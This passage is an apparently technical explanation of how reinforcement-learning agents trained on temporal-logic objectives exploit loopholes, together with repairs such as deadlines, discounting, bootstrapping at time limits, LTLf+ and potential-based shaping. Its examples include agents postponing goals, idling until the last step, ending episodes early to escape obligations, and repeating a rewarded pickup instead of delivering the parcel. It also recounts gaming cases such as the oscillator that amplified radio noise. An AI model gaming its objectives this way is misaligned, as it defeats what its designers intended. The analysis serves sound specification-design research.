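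A rule to jump as early as possible can also lower the chance of success. Suppose the charger takes one step to lock the robot in place, and the robot slides off during that step 10% of the time. If the robot jumps on arrival, it satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. If it waits for the lock before jumping, and drives back whenever it slides off, it succeeds with probability 1. The learner therefore has to work out how long to wait.

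*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports experiments comparing different automata for the same formula, in which the timing of the jump affected training. In one case, a four-state automaton allowed the jump only after two consecutive steps with the label "odd", while a three-state version did not have this restriction. With identical training settings, the agent reliably learned an optimal policy with the larger automaton but not with the smaller one. In another case, the agent succeeded with a 275-state automaton and failed with a 7-state one, because the larger automaton offered fewer choices at a time.

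Both automata in each pair represent the same formula, so these failures come from the learning process. Learners might have succeeded with the smaller automata under other training settings. Still, a designer who picks the most compact translation may be making the task harder to learn.

The agent also sees no reward for F G charger until it has committed and stayed put. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) uses the automaton to estimate how promising each of its states is, and steers exploration with those estimates. This helps an agent find the accepting part of the automaton, but it does not by itself break a tie between committing now and committing later.

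### When every postponement pays

Delay carries no penalty in the examples so far, but in one from Hahn and colleagues' 2023 paper, it increases the agent's reward. At every step, the agent chooses the letter a or b. Each a earns a reward of 1 and each b earns 0, and future rewards are discounted. The agent must also choose b infinitely often, and this requirement takes priority over the reward.

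With a discount of 0.9, an agent that always chooses a collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 but violates the requirement. An agent that first chooses b at step k loses the 0.9ᵏ it would have earned by choosing a, so it can collect at most 10 − 0.9ᵏ.

| Step of the first b | Highest possible return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 9.65 |
| 50 | 9.995 |
| Never | 10, but the agent violates the requirement |

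An agent can improve any schedule of b's by starting it later, but it cannot postpone b forever. Hahn and colleagues prove that there is therefore no optimal policy, even for an agent with unlimited memory.

A natural algorithm has this problem. It discards every action that lowers the chance of meeting the requirement, then maximises the reward with the actions that remain. A single *a* never lowers that chance, because the agent can always produce *b*'s afterwards, so the algorithm discards nothing and picks *a* at every step.

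Hahn and colleagues offer two ways to get a return close to 10 while meeting the requirement with probability 1. The agent can choose a for a fixed time and b from then on; 66 steps of a are enough for a return above 9.99. Or it can switch to b permanently with a small probability at each step. If that probability is 0.001, the expected return is about 9.90. Both methods require someone to decide how much reward to give up.

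Training has two phases. The agent first collects ordinary rewards, and at every step there is a fixed chance of moving to a phase in which only accepting transitions count. After training, the designer runs the first policy for a set number of steps and then switches to the second. On nine small tasks, with up to 1,254 states, the learned values matched exact calculations. One task, called "promises", gives the agent advances in return for a promise to fulfil an obligation later.

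They also suggest applying their method to a well-known boat-racing game, where an agent earns rewards for hitting targets, by adding the requirement that the agent eventually finishes the race. But if the targets keep giving rewards, finishing later always earns more, so the task has the same structure as the choice between a and b. Suppose circling earns 1 per step and the discount is 0.99. To come within 1% of the maximum, the boat has to circle for 459 steps before it heads for the finish. It then satisfies "eventually finish", but anyone watching the race would still call the behaviour a failure, so the learning problem has become an intent gap.

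### Why more experience gives no guarantee

Even a learner that handles ties perfectly may lack the data to choose the right action, like the robot at the jammed door with two unmarked buttons. Yang and colleagues use a pair of such environments to prove that this problem is general. The pair is like two buildings that differ only in which button leads to the office and which leads to a locked room.

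| | Building A | Building B |
|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | Office with probability p, otherwise nothing happens | Locked room with probability p, otherwise nothing happens |
| Button 2 | Locked room with probability p, otherwise nothing happens | Office with probability p, otherwise nothing happens |

In either building, a robot that knows the right button reaches the office with probability 1, since it can keep pressing. The guarantee at issue is called *probably approximately correct* (PAC). After some number N of samples, the learner must, with high probability, output a policy that is close to optimal. N may depend on the number of states and actions and on the required accuracy, but not on the unknown probabilities. The argument that no learner can meet this standard has three steps:

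1. Fix any N, say one million presses.
2. Choose p so small that the robot probably sees nothing happen. With p = 1 in 100 million, the chance that even one of the million presses has an effect is below 1%.
3. Without such an event, the robot's data are the same in both buildings, so it outputs the same policy. The probability that this policy reaches the office in building A and the probability that it does so in building B add up to at most 1. In at least one of the buildings, it therefore succeeds no more than half the time, although the optimum is 1.

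A larger N does not help, because p can be smaller still. The objective "Never enter the locked room" fails in the same two buildings. The theorem holds even for a learner that can place the robot in any state before each sample.

A fixed horizon removes the difficulty. If the robot has only 100 presses and p is 1 in 100 million, the chance of opening the door is at most one in a million, so a learner with no information about the door loses almost nothing. It also helps if the designer knows something about the environment, such as that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. About 3,000 presses then give a 95% chance of seeing what a button does.

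The theorem rules out a guarantee made in advance for every possible environment. It does not imply that learners usually fail, and many environments contain no such rare and decisive events. Where they do exist, a robot pressing the wrong button produces the same trace as one pressing the right button until one of these events occurs, so an engineer cannot tell them apart.

### Deadlines and promptness

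The most direct repair is a deadline, such as "reach the office within 50 steps". A finite trace can now refute the formula, so waiting forever visibly fails, and the PAC guarantee becomes possible. The state has to include a step counter, which can multiply the coffee robot's 324 product states by up to 51. (The end of a training episode also acts as a deadline, though not one that appears in the formula.)

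A deadline makes arrival time matter, but only through a sharp cutoff. A robot that always arrives on step 51 now scores 0, less than a robot that arrives on time once in ten runs and otherwise breaks down. Deadlines also don't make an agent prompt if waiting earns more reward. If the agent in the letter example must produce at least one b in every 50 steps, an optimal policy does exist, but it delays b as long as the formula allows. It repeatedly chooses a 49 times and then b, for a return of about 9.994.

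Often the person writing the objective does not know what deadline to set. *Prompt LTL* adds a version of "eventually" that requires a bound on the waiting time without specifying it. A robot whose deliveries come 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps apart delivers infinitely often, but it violates the prompt version because its waiting times grow without limit. A robot that delivers once every million steps satisfies it.

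Prompt LTL therefore rules out ever-growing delays but not long ones. For a single delivery, it adds nothing to "eventually" on any individual trace, since a robot that arrives does so after some finite number of steps. A finite trace still can't refute the requirement, so the sampling problem remains. The letter example still has no best policy, because the agent can always gain by choosing a larger bound. And if each delivery attempt fails with probability 0.1, any finite number of failures in a row is possible, so no single bound covers all runs.

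### Making the value fade with time

*Discounted LTL* keeps the usual operators but gives a formula less value the later it is fulfilled. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, by Alur, Bastani and colleagues, defines it with a discount factor λ below 1. "Eventually office" is worth λⁿ if the robot first reaches the office at step n, and 0 if it never does. "Always p" is worth 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n. The value of "φ and ψ" is the smaller of the values of φ and ψ.

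In the wait/go example, going at once is now worth 1, waiting one step is worth λ, and waiting forever is worth 0, so the choices are no longer tied. The sampling problem also disappears, because after k steps without an arrival, the run can be worth at most λᵏ. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) states a general result of this kind. Roughly, an objective is continuous if a long enough initial piece of a run fixes its value to within any chosen tolerance. Ordinary F office is not continuous, since its value can still be 0 or 1 after any number of steps without an arrival.

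Operators in Littman and colleagues' geometric LTL (GLTL) expire at random, which has a similar effect because the robot must reach the office before "eventually office" expires. If the expiry probability is 0.01 at each step, an arrival at step n counts with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is also its value in discounted LTL with λ = 0.99.

The table compares how these objectives rank two policies. One reaches the office immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise never reaches it. The other always arrives at step 100.

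| Objective | Immediate arrival, half the time | Certain arrival at step 100 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| F office | 0.5 | 1 | Certain arrival |
| Within 50 steps | 0.5 | 0 | Gamble |
| Within 200 steps | 0.5 | 1 | Certain arrival |
| Discounted LTL, λ = 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.37 | Gamble |
| GLTL, expiry probability 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.37 | Gamble |

Under ordinary discounting, this kind of gamble was a reward gap. Under discounted LTL, it is the correct choice because the specification now includes the preference for speed. If the author never wanted that preference, the repair has turned a reward gap into an intent gap.

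Discounting also weakens safety rules. With λ = 0.99, a robot that breaks its first vase at step 500 still scores 0.993 out of 1 on "always no broken vase". Such a small penalty may be acceptable for a vase but not for a collision with a person.

The new logics can make waiting optimal. Suppose an author asks the robot to eventually reach the office and always stay on its charger, which is one step from the office. In ordinary LTL, the two requirements contradict each other and every policy scores 0, which alerts the author to the mistake. In discounted LTL with λ = 0.99, the best policy stays on the charger for about 69 steps, until the trip and the stay have equal value, and then goes to the office, for a score of about 0.5. GLTL with an expiry probability of 0.01 leads to the same delay, but the score is about 0.25 because both requirements must be met and each is met with probability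 about 0.5.

If different operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In an example from Alur and colleagues, an agent spends a random number of steps in a starting state, then chooses how long to stay in a second state before moving on. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the best stay is about 69 steps after no delay in the starting state, 127 after a delay of 10 steps, and 203 after a delay of 20. So the agent has to remember the length of the delay, which has no upper limit. If all operators share a single discount factor, finite memory is enough, and software can translate the formula into a reward machine.

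Whoever writes the objective must also choose how quickly the value of reaching the goal falls with delay. Suppose a risky route to the office takes 10 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while a safe route takes 200 steps and always succeeds. With a GLTL expiry probability of 0.001, the risky route scores 0.89 and the safe one 0.82. With 0.0001, the scores are 0.90 and 0.98, so the safe route scores higher. Littman and colleagues designed GLTL to specify tasks independently of the environment, but here the right expiry probability depends on how long the routes are.

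Slower expiry keeps the meaning closer to ordinary LTL, but the learner then needs more accurate estimates. Suppose the robot patrolling the ledge slips with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, so its satisfaction probability in ordinary LTL is 0. In GLTL, that probability is 0.999 if the expiry probability is 0.1, and 0.91 if the expiry probability is 0.001. The slip barely affects the result at the faster rate, so a learner can overlook it, but at the slower rate the learner has to detect an event that happens once in 10,000 steps.

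## Using the end of the episode

A deadline is an intentional end point in the formula, and training in fixed-length episodes adds another. If the formula describes an endless task, someone has to decide what it means on a trace that stops, and that decision can change the task.

### What "again and again" means on a finite trace

The usual choice is LTLf, in which F and G look no further than the last step. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, warn that this logic can express less than it seems to at first sight. For example, G F p ("p again and again") and F G p ("eventually p forever") are different requirements on an infinite trace, but in LTLf both mean only that p holds at the last step:

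1. G F p requires F p at every step, including the last, where p itself must hold because no later step remains. Conversely, if p holds at the last step, F p is true at every step.
2. F G p requires p from some step to the end, which includes the last step. Conversely, if p holds at the last step, G p is true there, so F G p is true.

*Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) notes the same collapse for G F and adds that formulas with one temporal operator directly inside another are generally uninteresting in LTLf.

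Suppose a patrol robot must keep returning to a gate, specified as G F gate, and its episodes last 100 steps. The robot can stand next to the gate for 99 steps, move onto it at step 100 and receive the full sparse acceptance reward of 1, the same as a robot that visited the gate throughout the episode. If the designer also subtracts 0.001 per move to save the battery, a robot that moves at every step and ends at the gate receives 0.9, while the idle one receives 0.999, so the learner has a reason to idle.

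If the author meant the formula as LTL, this is a reward gap, because the return is at its maximum whether or not the robot would ever visit the gate again. If the author chose LTLf without noticing the collapse, it is an intent gap.

The opposite failure occurs when the robot has to alternate between two places. On an infinite trace, a robot that goes back and forth satisfies G F gate ∧ G F dock. In LTLf, the formula requires the robot to be at both the gate and the dock at the last step, which is impossible if they are different places. Every policy then satisfies the formula with probability 0 and never earns the sparse reward. An engineer will notice this failure but may miss the idle patrol robot's, because that robot gets a perfect score.

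### Strong and weak next

The formula for endless coffee rounds, G F(coffee ∧ X F office), has a further problem. In LTLf, it requires coffee ∧ X F office at the last step, which has no next step for X to refer to. Logicians therefore distinguish two operators:

- *Strong next*, written X! φ, requires that a next step exists and that φ holds there. It is always false at the last step.
- *Weak next*, written N φ, requires φ at the next step only if there is one. It is always true at the last step.

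*Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) uses the strong next operator, X!, to define the proposition "last" as ¬X! true, which holds only at the final step.

No finite trace satisfies the coffee formula with strong next. With weak next, a trace satisfies it whenever the robot is at the coffee machine at the last step, even if the robot has never been to the office.

The choice also matters in simpler rules, such as "if the valve is open, it must be closed at the next step". With weak next, the agent can open the valve at step 100, the last step, and leave it open without violating the rule. If opening the valve earns extra reward, the agent has a reason to do this in every episode. With strong next, opening the valve at step 100 violates the rule, even if the agent would have closed it one step later.

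Standard simplifications can conflate the two operators. On infinite traces, "not next p" and "next not p" are equivalent, so software may replace one with the other. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith, 2018) points out that this equivalence fails for strong next on finite traces. At the last step, X! p and X! ¬p are both false, so ¬X! p is true while X! ¬p is false.

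Some software avoids finite traces by adding an "end" event that repeats forever, with every other proposition false. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, show that this often preserves a formula's meaning, but that earlier work was wrong to assume it always does. F office and G ¬decoration ("never on a decoration") keep their truth values. But G F gate becomes false on every padded trace, because the robot is never at the gate after the end. The safety rule also becomes false as soon as the padding starts if it is worded as "always on plain floor".

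### Three readings of an interrupted run

LTLf treats the last step as the true end of the run. A training episode often stops only because the clock ran out, and the run could have continued. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, studied this situation for hardware simulations and defined three ways to judge an interrupted, or truncated, trace:

- The *weak* reading accepts the trace if nothing has gone wrong yet.
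- The *neutral* reading is the ordinary LTLf reading.
- The *strong* reading accepts the trace only if everything needed to establish the formula has already happened.

The strong reading suits a test meant to run until it has confirmed the correct output, while the weak reading suits a monitor that runs alongside another test and cannot control how long that test runs. Both readings extend the operators past the end of the trace, where every formula counts as true under the weak reading and false under the strong one. F φ is therefore weakly true on every finite trace, and G φ is strongly true on none.

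Now take G(request → F grant) and a trace of 100 steps with a request at the last step and no grant there.

| Reading | Verdict | Reason | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | True | A grant could still come after step 100 | Any behaviour, because every finite trace passes |
| Neutral | False | No grant comes by step 100 | Having no unanswered request at step 100 |
| Strong | False | No finite trace can establish an "always" formula | None, because every finite trace fails |

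Only the neutral reading gives a learner a useful signal, but it also has a loophole. A single grant at step 100 answers every earlier request, because F grant sets no deadline and does not tie the grant to a particular request.

Suppose a request arrives with probability 0.02 at each step and a prompt robot grants it one step later. A request at step 100 usually goes unanswered, so the prompt robot fails in about 2% of episodes. A robot that ignores every request until step 100 and then issues one grant never fails. The neutral reading therefore ranks this robot above the prompt one, even though its service is worse.

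A third truth value doesn't solve the problem. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) describe LTL3, a logic by Bauer and colleagues in which a finite trace is judged "true", "false" or "?". The request formula gets "?" on every finite trace, since any trace could be extended to satisfy or violate it. That verdict is correct, but a learner needs a number, and whatever number the designer assigns to "?", all behaviour gets the same reward.

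A search can exploit a short scoring window. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2002 case in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that should produce a steady signal, at 25 kHz. The scoring function sampled the output for 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at that frequency. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and those waves happened to be stable enough over 2 milliseconds to score well.

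This example is historical, and the algorithm selected circuits instead of training an agent. The 2-millisecond window was only part of the problem, since the scoring function also gave some credit for noise. Still, the intended requirement was "always steady", and the score could only measure steadiness within that window.

### Agents that end the run themselves

An agent that decides when the run stops can do more than exploit a fixed last step. In the version of LTLf synthesis that Camacho and colleagues use, the controller sends an "end" signal exactly once in every run, because the aim is to produce programs that terminate. This works well for "fetch one coffee, then stop", but when a task has continuing duties, the controller can avoid the remaining ones by ending the run.

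A learner can make an "always avoid" clause easier to satisfy by ending the episode early. Suppose a robot on a ledge falls with probability 0.001 at each step. If it patrols for 1,000 steps, it satisfies G ¬fall with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If it ends the episode before moving, it satisfies the formula with probability 1. Adding F delivered would require it to make one delivery, but it could still stop immediately afterwards, even if other customers were waiting.

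A learner can also avoid obligations by ending the episode early. A robot that ends its run before the first request satisfies G(request → F grant) vacuously. If a request is already open, the robot can still stop without failing under the weak reading of the formula. Under the neutral reading it fails, so it has to stop before the request arrives or grant the request first.

Eisner and colleagues compare the weak reading to a hardware reset, which cancels all outstanding obligations. This is reasonable when an operator controls the reset, but an agent that controls it can trigger it to avoid meeting an obligation. A monitor that rewards the agent unless it has detected a violation creates the same incentive, even if nobody chose the weak reading deliberately.

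A learner that controls when the episode ends can also escape assumptions about the environment more easily. The earlier specification for deliveries through a door was G F open → G F delivered. In LTLf it means "if the door is open at the last step, a delivery happens at the last step". The robot can satisfy this by ending the run while the door is shut, so it doesn't need to park in front of the door forever. If the door is shut half the time, the robot will rarely have to wait long.

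The designer can stop the robot from choosing when its shift ends by taking away its "end" signal. Requiring a minimum shift length of, say, 100 steps would stop the robot from quitting at once, but it could still choose a convenient moment after step 100.

Many simulators stop the episode when a robot falls over, which gives the agent an "end" signal that nobody intended. Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 0.02 per step to encourage speed, and the office is 60 steps away. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it arrives, which happens 90% of the time, and a failed trip also takes 60 steps. Walking has an expected return of 0.9 − 60 × 0.02 = −0.3. Falling over on the first step has a higher return, −0.02, although the robot then never satisfies F office. A penalty of 0.01 would raise the expected return of walking to 0.3 and remove the incentive to fall, but the safe size of the penalty depends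 on the length of the route.

Systems that generate whole trajectories raise a similar issue. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli et al., 2026) trains neural networks on recorded runs to generate sequences of states, actions and rewards. The training objective combines imitating the recordings with satisfying an LTLf formula. Every recorded run finishes with an end marker, and a sequence without one counts as incomplete and as not satisfying the formula.

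This rule prevents one part of the software from treating a sequence as finished while another treats it as cut off. It also closes the weak loophole, since a run that breaks off earns no credit. But for "always avoid the hazard", the formula alone favours placing the end marker as early as possible. Imitating the recordings counters this, because they have realistic lengths. The result presumably depends on how much weight the designer gives to the formula and to imitation.

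### What learning experiments have shown

These incentives follow from arithmetic, but the experimental evidence is less direct. Dharna and colleagues recount two relevant cases. In the older one, from 2019, Samvelyan and colleagues trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The rewards rose as expected, but the agents had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. The game's built-in software then took over the units and fought competently.

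The agents had ended their own part in the episode but not the episode itself. The researchers changed the simulator's boundary rules so that the built-in software no longer took over. The account is an anecdote and gives no success rates, but it involves trained agents and a handover that the designers had not anticipated.

The second case shows that an episode-ending rule can define part of the task. In a standard benchmark, a simulated humanoid must walk, and the trial stops if its torso drops below a set height. The rule saves computing time and makes learning easier, because the penalties the robot receives while thrashing on the ground would otherwise count against the ten seconds of good walking that came before.

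Batra and colleagues (2024) removed the height rule. Their algorithm searched for as many different gaits as possible, measured by the share of time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that any gait would require at least one foot to touch the ground at some point. Without the rule, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

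That was a legitimate discovery for an algorithm that collects unusual gaits. A designer who wanted a walking robot would have required it to stay upright, but that requirement would have been only in the reset rule, not in a formula such as `F finish_line`.

Neither case involved a temporal formula, and neither agent stopped in order to avoid a requirement. The cases make it plausible that a learner would use an available exit, but they don't show how often this would happen with formula-based rewards.

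### Repairs for time limits

The right repair depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If a robot really has only 100 steps, its state should include the remaining time. Suppose the robot can take two routes to the office from a junction. The long route takes 30 steps and always succeeds, while the shortcut takes 5 steps and succeeds 70% of the time. The robot arrives at the junction with 50 steps left in half of its episodes and 20 in the other half.

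Without a clock, a robot that always takes the long route succeeds 50% of the time, and one that always takes the shortcut succeeds 70% of the time. With a clock, the robot can take the long route when it has time and the shortcut when it does not, which raises the success rate to 85%. The clock closes a learning gap, but like the step counter for a deadline, it multiplies the number of states, here by up to 100.

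A clock makes the collapse of G F easier to exploit and does nothing to prevent it. The idle patrol robot has to move at exactly step 100, and the robot that batches its grants has to know which step is last. Neither could time its one useful action reliably without a clock or some other way of counting steps.

If the time limit exists only for convenience in training, the learner should not treat reaching it as the end of the task. Q-learning's updates use estimates of future rewards, which is called *bootstrapping*. At the end of an episode, the usual update leaves this estimate out, as if all later rewards were 0. That is correct after a fatal fall, but wrong when the time limit interrupts a patrol that would have continued.

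Suppose the patrol robot visits the gate every ten steps and gets a reward of 1 each time, with γ = 0.99. The return from one visit onwards is 1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 10.5. If the time limit falls just after a visit, the usual update pulls the estimate for that move towards 1, whereas bootstrapping at the time limit pulls it towards 10.5 once the later estimates are accurate.

The software has to distinguish a true ending, such as a fall, from a time limit. If it treats a fall as a time limit, it adds an estimate of future reward after the fall, which no later experience will correct. Bootstrapping also needs rewards during the episode, such as one for each accepting visit. It cannot fix a sparse reward computed from the finished trace, because the LTLf verdict that determines the reward already depends on the time limit.

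*Training without resets* removes the artificial ending. The agent learns in one continuous run, so it has no last step to aim for and encounters situations more than 100 steps from the start. This suits endless tasks and the average-reward objectives discussed earlier. But the robot on the ledge would fall after 1,000 steps on average and learn nothing more, so the method requires an environment where the agent can recover from its mistakes. As with the humanoid, the designer also has to write down any requirement that the resets used to enforce. And without a time limit, the agent can again put off an "eventually" goal forever.

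### Quantifying over prefixes with LTLf+

None of those repairs restores the meaning of G F. LTLf+, which Aminof and colleagues introduced in 2025, does so by applying LTLf formulas to the *prefixes* of an infinite trace, meaning its initial pieces of every length. As Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, explain, each LTLf formula gets one of four quantifiers:

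| Quantifier | Prefixes that must satisfy the formula | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| ∃ | At least one | ∃ F office: the robot reaches the office |
| ∀ | Every one | ∀ G ¬decoration: the robot never steps on a decoration |
| ∀∃ | Infinitely many | ∀∃ F(gate ∧ last): the robot returns to the gate again and again |
| ∃∀ | All but finitely many | ∃∀ F(charger ∧ last): the robot eventually stays on its charger forever |

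The last two rows are now different requirements, although both constrain only the last step of a prefix. The patrol between two places also becomes possible, because in ∀∃ F(gate ∧ last) ∧ ∀∃ F(dock ∧ last), some prefixes can end at the gate and others at the dock.

The word "last" is essential. ∀∃ F gate would hold after a single visit, because every longer prefix also contains that visit.

For requests, the LTLf+ formula ∀∃ G(request → F grant) requires infinitely many prefixes to end with no request unanswered, which is equivalent to the original LTL formula. A robot that issues one grant at step 100 and then ignores all further requests satisfies the neutral reading at step 100 but violates the LTLf+ formula.

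Weinhuber and colleagues also give the first translation from LTL to LTLf+, so users can keep their existing formulas. The method rewrites the formula into a standard form, which can make it exponentially longer, and then translates each part in time proportional to its length. Translating LTL to an automaton this way is doubly exponential in the worst case, the same order of growth as without LTLf+. The advantage is that most of the work uses automata on finite traces, which software can minimize efficiently.

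LTLf+ fixes the specification, but a learner still needs a reward that reflects "infinitely many prefixes". Giving a discounted reward for each successful prefix can bring back the reward gap described earlier. A 100-step test also cannot show whether a ∀∃ requirement holds, just as it could not for the original LTL formula.

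## Collecting partial credit in reward machines and shaped rewards

A reward that arrives only when the whole task is done is hard to learn from. Suppose a task has four stages, and an agent exploring at random completes each with probability 1 in 20. It finishes all four in about one episode out of 160,000, and in the other episodes the reward doesn't show which stages it completed. Camacho and colleagues note that learning from sparse rewards can take millions of exploratory episodes. Designers therefore often reward progress too, which creates a loophole if the agent can earn more by repeating a stage than by finishing the task.

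### A parcel that never arrives

Suppose a robot should pick up a parcel and take it to an office, and its reward machine has these transitions:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed | Picks up the parcel | Carrying | 1 |
| Carrying | Drops the parcel | Empty-handed | 0 |
| Carrying | Reaches the office | Delivered (the run ends) | 5 |

The robot can pick up the parcel on its first move and reach the office in ten more steps. With γ = 0.9, delivering the parcel has a return of 1 + 5 × 0.9¹⁰, or 2.74. A robot that repeatedly picks up the parcel and drops it earns 1 on every second step, for a return of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26. The learner therefore favors repeating the pickup over delivering the parcel.

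If the office is d steps from the pickup point, juggling wins whenever

1/(1 − γ²) > 1 + 5γᵈ.

| γ | Return from juggling | Longest trip for which delivering wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 3 steps |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 4 steps |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1 step |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | None |

For a trip of five steps or more, juggling earns a higher return than delivering at every discount factor, because a low γ makes the distant delivery nearly worthless and a high γ makes the endless series of pickups worth more than 5.

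A larger delivery reward can fix any one case. For a ten-step trip, it has to exceed 12.2 with γ = 0.9 and about 54 with γ = 0.99. For a 100-step trip with γ = 0.99, it has to exceed about 135. But the designer would have to know the trip's length in advance, and a very large final reward makes the pickup reward less useful as a guide.

### Charging for lost progress

The loop exists because the robot keeps its reward for the pickup after it drops the parcel. *Potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, takes the reward back. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states closer to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an additional

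γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the parcel task, let the potential be 1 while the robot carries the parcel and 0 otherwise, and let the task itself reward only delivery. With γ = 0.9, the rewards change as follows.

| | Original machine | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 1 | 0.9 |
| Carry for one step | 0 | −0.1 |
| Drop | 0 | −1 |
| Deliver | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| *Return:* juggle forever | 5.26 | 0 |
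| *Return:* pick up and hold forever | 1 | 0 |
| *Return:* deliver after ten steps | 2.74 | 1.74 |

The drop costs 1 but comes one step after the pickup, so its discounted cost is 0.9, exactly what the pickup earned. The same cancellation happens over any run, as it did without a discount in Bacchiani's distance shaping. If Φ₀, Φ₁, …, Φ_N are the potentials of the states along the way, the discounted payments add up to

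(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + … + γᴺ⁻¹(γΦ_N − Φ_{N−1}) = γᴺΦ_N − Φ₀.

In an endless run the term γᴺΦ_N shrinks to 0, which leaves −Φ₀. Shaping changes the return of every policy by this same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The formula needs the factor γ because, with Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, each pickup and drop would give the robot a net discounted reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single moves around a cycle can still earn positive rewards, so the guarantee is weaker than "a cycle earns nothing". The total for a cycle is 0 only if γ is 1 or the cycle starts at a state with potential 0.

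An example from Camacho and colleagues shows why positive shaping rewards can be harmless. They compute potentials automatically by treating the reward machine as a small planning problem. For coffee delivery with γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 at the start and −1 once the robot has coffee. It is 0 after a delivery, and also after the robot steps on a decoration and can no longer complete the task. Stepping on a decoration therefore gives an immediate shaping reward of 0.9 or 1, although the task forbids it.

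| Behaviour | Return without shaping | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee in four moves | 0.729 | 1.629 |
| Step on a decoration on the first move | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wander forever without coffee | 0 | 0.9 |

The wandering robot collects 0.09 at every step, for a total of 0.9. All three behaviours gain exactly 0.9, so delivery still has the highest return. An engineer who saw only the list of rewards might reasonably think they encouraged the robot to break things.

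Camacho and colleagues tested this shaping in three environments, with 30 runs in each. It sped up learning considerably in two grid worlds but did not help in WaterWorld, where an agent has to touch moving coloured balls. WaterWorld was the only environment where they used neural networks, and they did not explain the result. In tabular Q-learning, shaping is equivalent to starting with better value estimates, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against assuming that this equivalence carries over to neural networks.

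### When the potentials do not cancel

The guarantee depends on both the start and the end of a run. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the final state must have a potential of 0, because no later step subtracts that potential and γᴺΦ_N would otherwise stay in the return. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) adds that this leftover term depends on the agent's actions, because the agent can influence where it ends up.

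Suppose the parcel robot's shift ends after 20 steps, and the only way to the office is a staircase on which it falls 95% of the time. Trying to deliver has an expected return of 0.05 × 1.74, or 0.087. A robot that picks up the parcel and holds it until the shift ends keeps a leftover of 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. The learner will therefore hold the parcel, although the task doesn't reward that.

Incorrect final potentials can also make an agent too cautious. Parac and colleagues define the potential of a machine state as the number of states minus the distance to the accepting state. In their coffee machine, the potential is 3 both before and after the robot gets coffee, and 4 when it succeeds. If the robot steps on a decoration, the potential is minus infinity, which they replace in practice with a large negative number. Suppose that number is −100 and, for simplicity, γ is 1. The task reward is 1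 for success, −1 for stepping on a decoration and 0 if time runs out.

| Outcome | Task reward | Shaping total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 |
| Time runs out | 0 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 |
| Broken decoration | −1 | −100 − 3 = −103 | −104 |

A route that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise breaks a decoration averages 0.8 on the task reward, which is better than doing nothing, but −8.6 with shaping, which is worse. In the experiments by Parac and colleagues, shaping sped up learning on the coffee task and slightly raised returns, measured without the shaping rewards. The distortion evidently did little damage there, but the formula does not guarantee this in general.

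*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits Grześ (2017) with the standard fix of setting the potential of every final state to 0. This removes some of the help that shaping was meant to give. If only the goal earns a task reward, every run that misses it has the same return, whether the robot got as far as the office door or never moved. The paper therefore keeps nonzero final potentials to speed up learning, although this may change the best policy. If the time limit exists only for convenience in training, bootstrapping can avoid this trade-off, because the estimate of future reward already includes the later subtraction of the potential.

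The term −Φ₀ at the start of a run is the same for every policy only if the policy cannot influence the starting state. Random starts are harmless as long as the environment chooses them. The problem arises if, for example, the robot can choose whether to begin its shift with the parcel already loaded. Starting loaded saves a step and raises the task return from 1.74 to 1.94. However, the robot then starts at potential 1, which lowers the shaped return to 0.94, so the learner chooses to start without the parcel.

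### Paying once per round

In an endless task, the agent needs intermediate rewards in every round. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2025) propose a method for providing them, called CyclER, in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*. Their running example is Flat World, where an agent must repeatedly visit a red, a green and a yellow region and never enter a blue one. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching an accepting state, it gets nothing until it has visited all three colours.

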